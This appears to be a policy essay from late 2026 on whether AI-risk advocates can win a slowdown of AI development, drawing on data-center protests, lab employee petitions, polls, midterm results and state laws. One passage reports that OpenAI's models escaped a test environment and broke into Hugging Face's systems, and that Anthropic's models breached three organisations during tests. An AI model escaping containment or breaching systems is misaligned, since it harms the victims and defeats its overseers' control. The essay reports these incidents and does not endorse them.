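AI-risk advocates helped create Humans First, though it looks like an ally from outside their movement. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying nonprofit, incorporated the organisation in January 2026. The center also gave it a start-up loan. Humans First began with left-wing and right-wing branches, then became purely conservative in April under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party leader who helped organise the rally before the January 6 riot.

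Kremer led a letter from conservative leaders calling for strict vetting of AI, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING* names Steve Bannon as another signer. Mandatory vetting could delay a new model's release but, like the review in the Sanders bill, might not stop a company from using it internally.

Humans First's public campaign has been mostly about data centers. On July 18 it coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026), though only about a dozen people came to the one in Atlanta. At a protest of more than 30 people in Kenilworth, New Jersey, those who spoke to Transformer had come to stop a local data center and knew little about Humans First beyond its name. If the developer satisfied the protesters, Humans First would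 probably lose them and keep only its leaders, who care about AI itself.

Even the leaders of Humans First don't want the national moratorium that the Sanders bill offers. A preview version of the group's website, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, rejects one and defends each community's right to fight for a fair deal. It lists existential risk last among seven dangers from AI.

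The group's origins also make it vulnerable. The Center for AI Safety has received more than $10.5 million from a funder rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Some conservatives suspect that Humans First is a front for that movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) discussed this suspicion in May. Transformer, which has the same funder, reports that this criticism isn't widespread but comes from people close to the president.

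### The people who build AI

The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow that process.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said many of them "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want the option to slow down, with a neutral body to check that every company does so at the same time. A company that slowed alone would lose ground to its rivals.

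This support has nothing to do with bills or water, so no concession to a town would weaken it. It also comes from people who are hard to replace. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But the signers are a small minority of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count that puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

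Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. An employer's approval makes the company more likely to cooperate with a slowdown, but it also suggests that the request doesn't yet require the company to give up much. The US government could meet the request by funding verification research and opening talks with China, while the companies kept building.

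Some scientists have gone further and backed a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a call for the prohibition in October 2025. It would last until there was broad scientific agreement that companies could develop superintelligence safely, along with strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the call, and the Center for AI Safety newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures.

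This demand would slow the most advanced AI more directly than the others would, and a company can't meet it by paying someone. But the signers have no formal power over AI companies, and other scientists disagree with them. They need a government to act, so in a democracy public opinion is important.

### Polls before and after the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other disclosures followed, including Anthropic's admission that its models had breached three organisations during tests. If these events turned the public against AI, polls from September and October should show more opposition than earlier ones.

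Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the clearest comparison because the pollster repeated its questions. On the pace of AI, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* has a February figure, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) has an AP-NORC figure from September.

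| Question | Before the incidents | After |
|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
| AI is "advancing too quickly" (Pew Research Center), or "developing" too quickly (Labow) | 63% (February 17–23, 2026) | 64% (September 24–28, 2026) |

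The share who think AI is moving too fast hardly changed. Pew also recorded 16% as not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Among people who picked a speed, the share saying "too quickly" was 75% in February and 65% in September. The drop probably reflects the different answer options more than a real change in opinion, but there is no sign of a surge in concern.

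In a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute wants that outcome, so the survey's wording deserves some caution. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (August 2026), 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

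The share of people who put AI in their top five issues rose by 4 points in the eight months to August and by 10 points in the next two months. The incidents may have caused some of this, but at the time candidates were also running ads about data centers, and AI executives were calling for a slower pace.

Another survey suggests that demand for AI regulation doesn't simply follow anger about data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with mostly the same people in February–March and again between June 16 and July 19, before OpenAI connected its models to the attack. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share saying that government had done "too little" to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. Perhaps opposition to data centers could also fall without reducing demand for regulation.

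### Concern that doesn't decide votes

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But they may not vote on it. Even in October, only 21% of Navigator's respondents put AI in their top five issues, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living.

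Estimates of how much AI and data centers mattered in the midterm elections differ widely. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI was the main reason for only 1% of votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC exit poll, 23% called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Both results could be right, because a voter can call several issues major but have only one main reason. AI rarely decides a vote, but data centers can add to a voter's other reasons for disliking a candidate.

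In South Carolina's Senate race, for example, Senator Darlene Graham received $4.5 million in AI industry money but lost to Annie Andrews, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Andrews's advertisements linked Graham to data centers and the cost of living. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that pro-AI political funds bet more on this race than on any other in the general election. Public First, a rival fund that wants AI regulated, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

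Public First has a point, but Andrews campaigned on data centers and prices, not on the risk of losing control of AI. Without local anger about those issues, a candidate running against AI money would have had less to say to voters. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of writing had records favouring the AI industry. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Republicans were losing across the country that night and many who kept their seats may have had similar records.

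AI-risk advocates may still do better in Congress if they avoid the issue of data centers. Newsweek scored members from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) in five areas. The parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but far apart on data centers, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. A bill on testing AI models could attract votes from both parties that a bill on data centers would lose.

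There is also some evidence that advocates can make their case without data centers, though it would be harder. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the argument that worked with both began with current problems, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and ended with catastrophe. The current problems included jobs, privacy and harm to children as well as data centers. Focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't report how well the argument worked without data centers.

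### Three state laws on advanced AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and these laws are the best test of whether AI-risk advocates can win anything without data center opponents. California's came first, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who speak up. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and its formal sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, none of which is a data center group.

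New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. The parents' letter was part of the campaign for her signature. The legislature didn't pass the state's data center bill until June 2026.

The dates suggest that data center opponents weren't needed to pass the laws in either state. Their movement was much smaller in 2025, and the laws' main public supporters were technology policy groups, parents and an AI company. Individual opponents may also have written to their legislators. Illinois is less informative, because data centers were already a national issue by 2026 and may have made its legislators more eager to regulate AI companies.

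But none of the three laws limits how fast companies can develop AI. A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers take precautions before training and given the state power to sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, even though the actors' union supported it. AI-risk advocates have therefore shown that they can win disclosure rules without data center opponents, but not that they can win a slowdown.

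The laws' sponsors seem to agree that the laws aren't enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from the three states called on AI companies to negotiate a common pace, with independent checks. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and they didn't mention data centers.

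New York Governor Hochul insisted on weakening the AI safety bill in 2025, but in 2026 she paused permits for large data centers while a bill to do so awaited her signature. She was facing re-election, and neighbours of a proposed data center had given her a more immediate reason to act. AI-risk advocates might need that kind of pressure to win a law that slows AI.

### Allies without a local veto

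None of the remaining allies can refuse a developer permission to build. A nurses' union can strike against a hospital and an AI researcher can resign, but a county can delay the reference campus by rejecting it, even if its officials know nothing about AI. The remaining allies would need to persuade Congress, a state legislature or the companies themselves.

At the federal level, President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* suggests they will probably begin by investigating technology companies. Hearings could reveal more incidents and keep the public interested, but they wouldn't limit AI training.

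The industry also has much more money. The pro-AI fund Leading the Future began with $140 million, while the Guardrails Alliance, a group of AI company employees, relies on small donations, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Public First, which wants regulation, received at least $20 million from Anthropic, so part of the pro-regulation side's budget depends on a company that is racing to build advanced AI.

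Companies could also offer these allies a separate concession, such as an outside audit, which costs a company far less than a delay. On September 29, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An outside audit also resembles what many voters want, since 48% of Navigator's respondents named independent experts among those they most trust to regulate AI.

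The accord would probably appeal most to conservatives who trust Trump. It gives company staff part of the outside checking they asked for, but no way to slow all companies at once. It offers little to nurses, professors or parents, and nothing to scientists who want a ban. In early October, Navigator found that two-thirds of Americans still wanted more regulation, although many of them may not have heard of the accord, which had been signed only days before.

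Like the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. States can write the pledge into tariffs, but a legislature would have to pass a new law to require AI audits and give someone the power to act on the findings.
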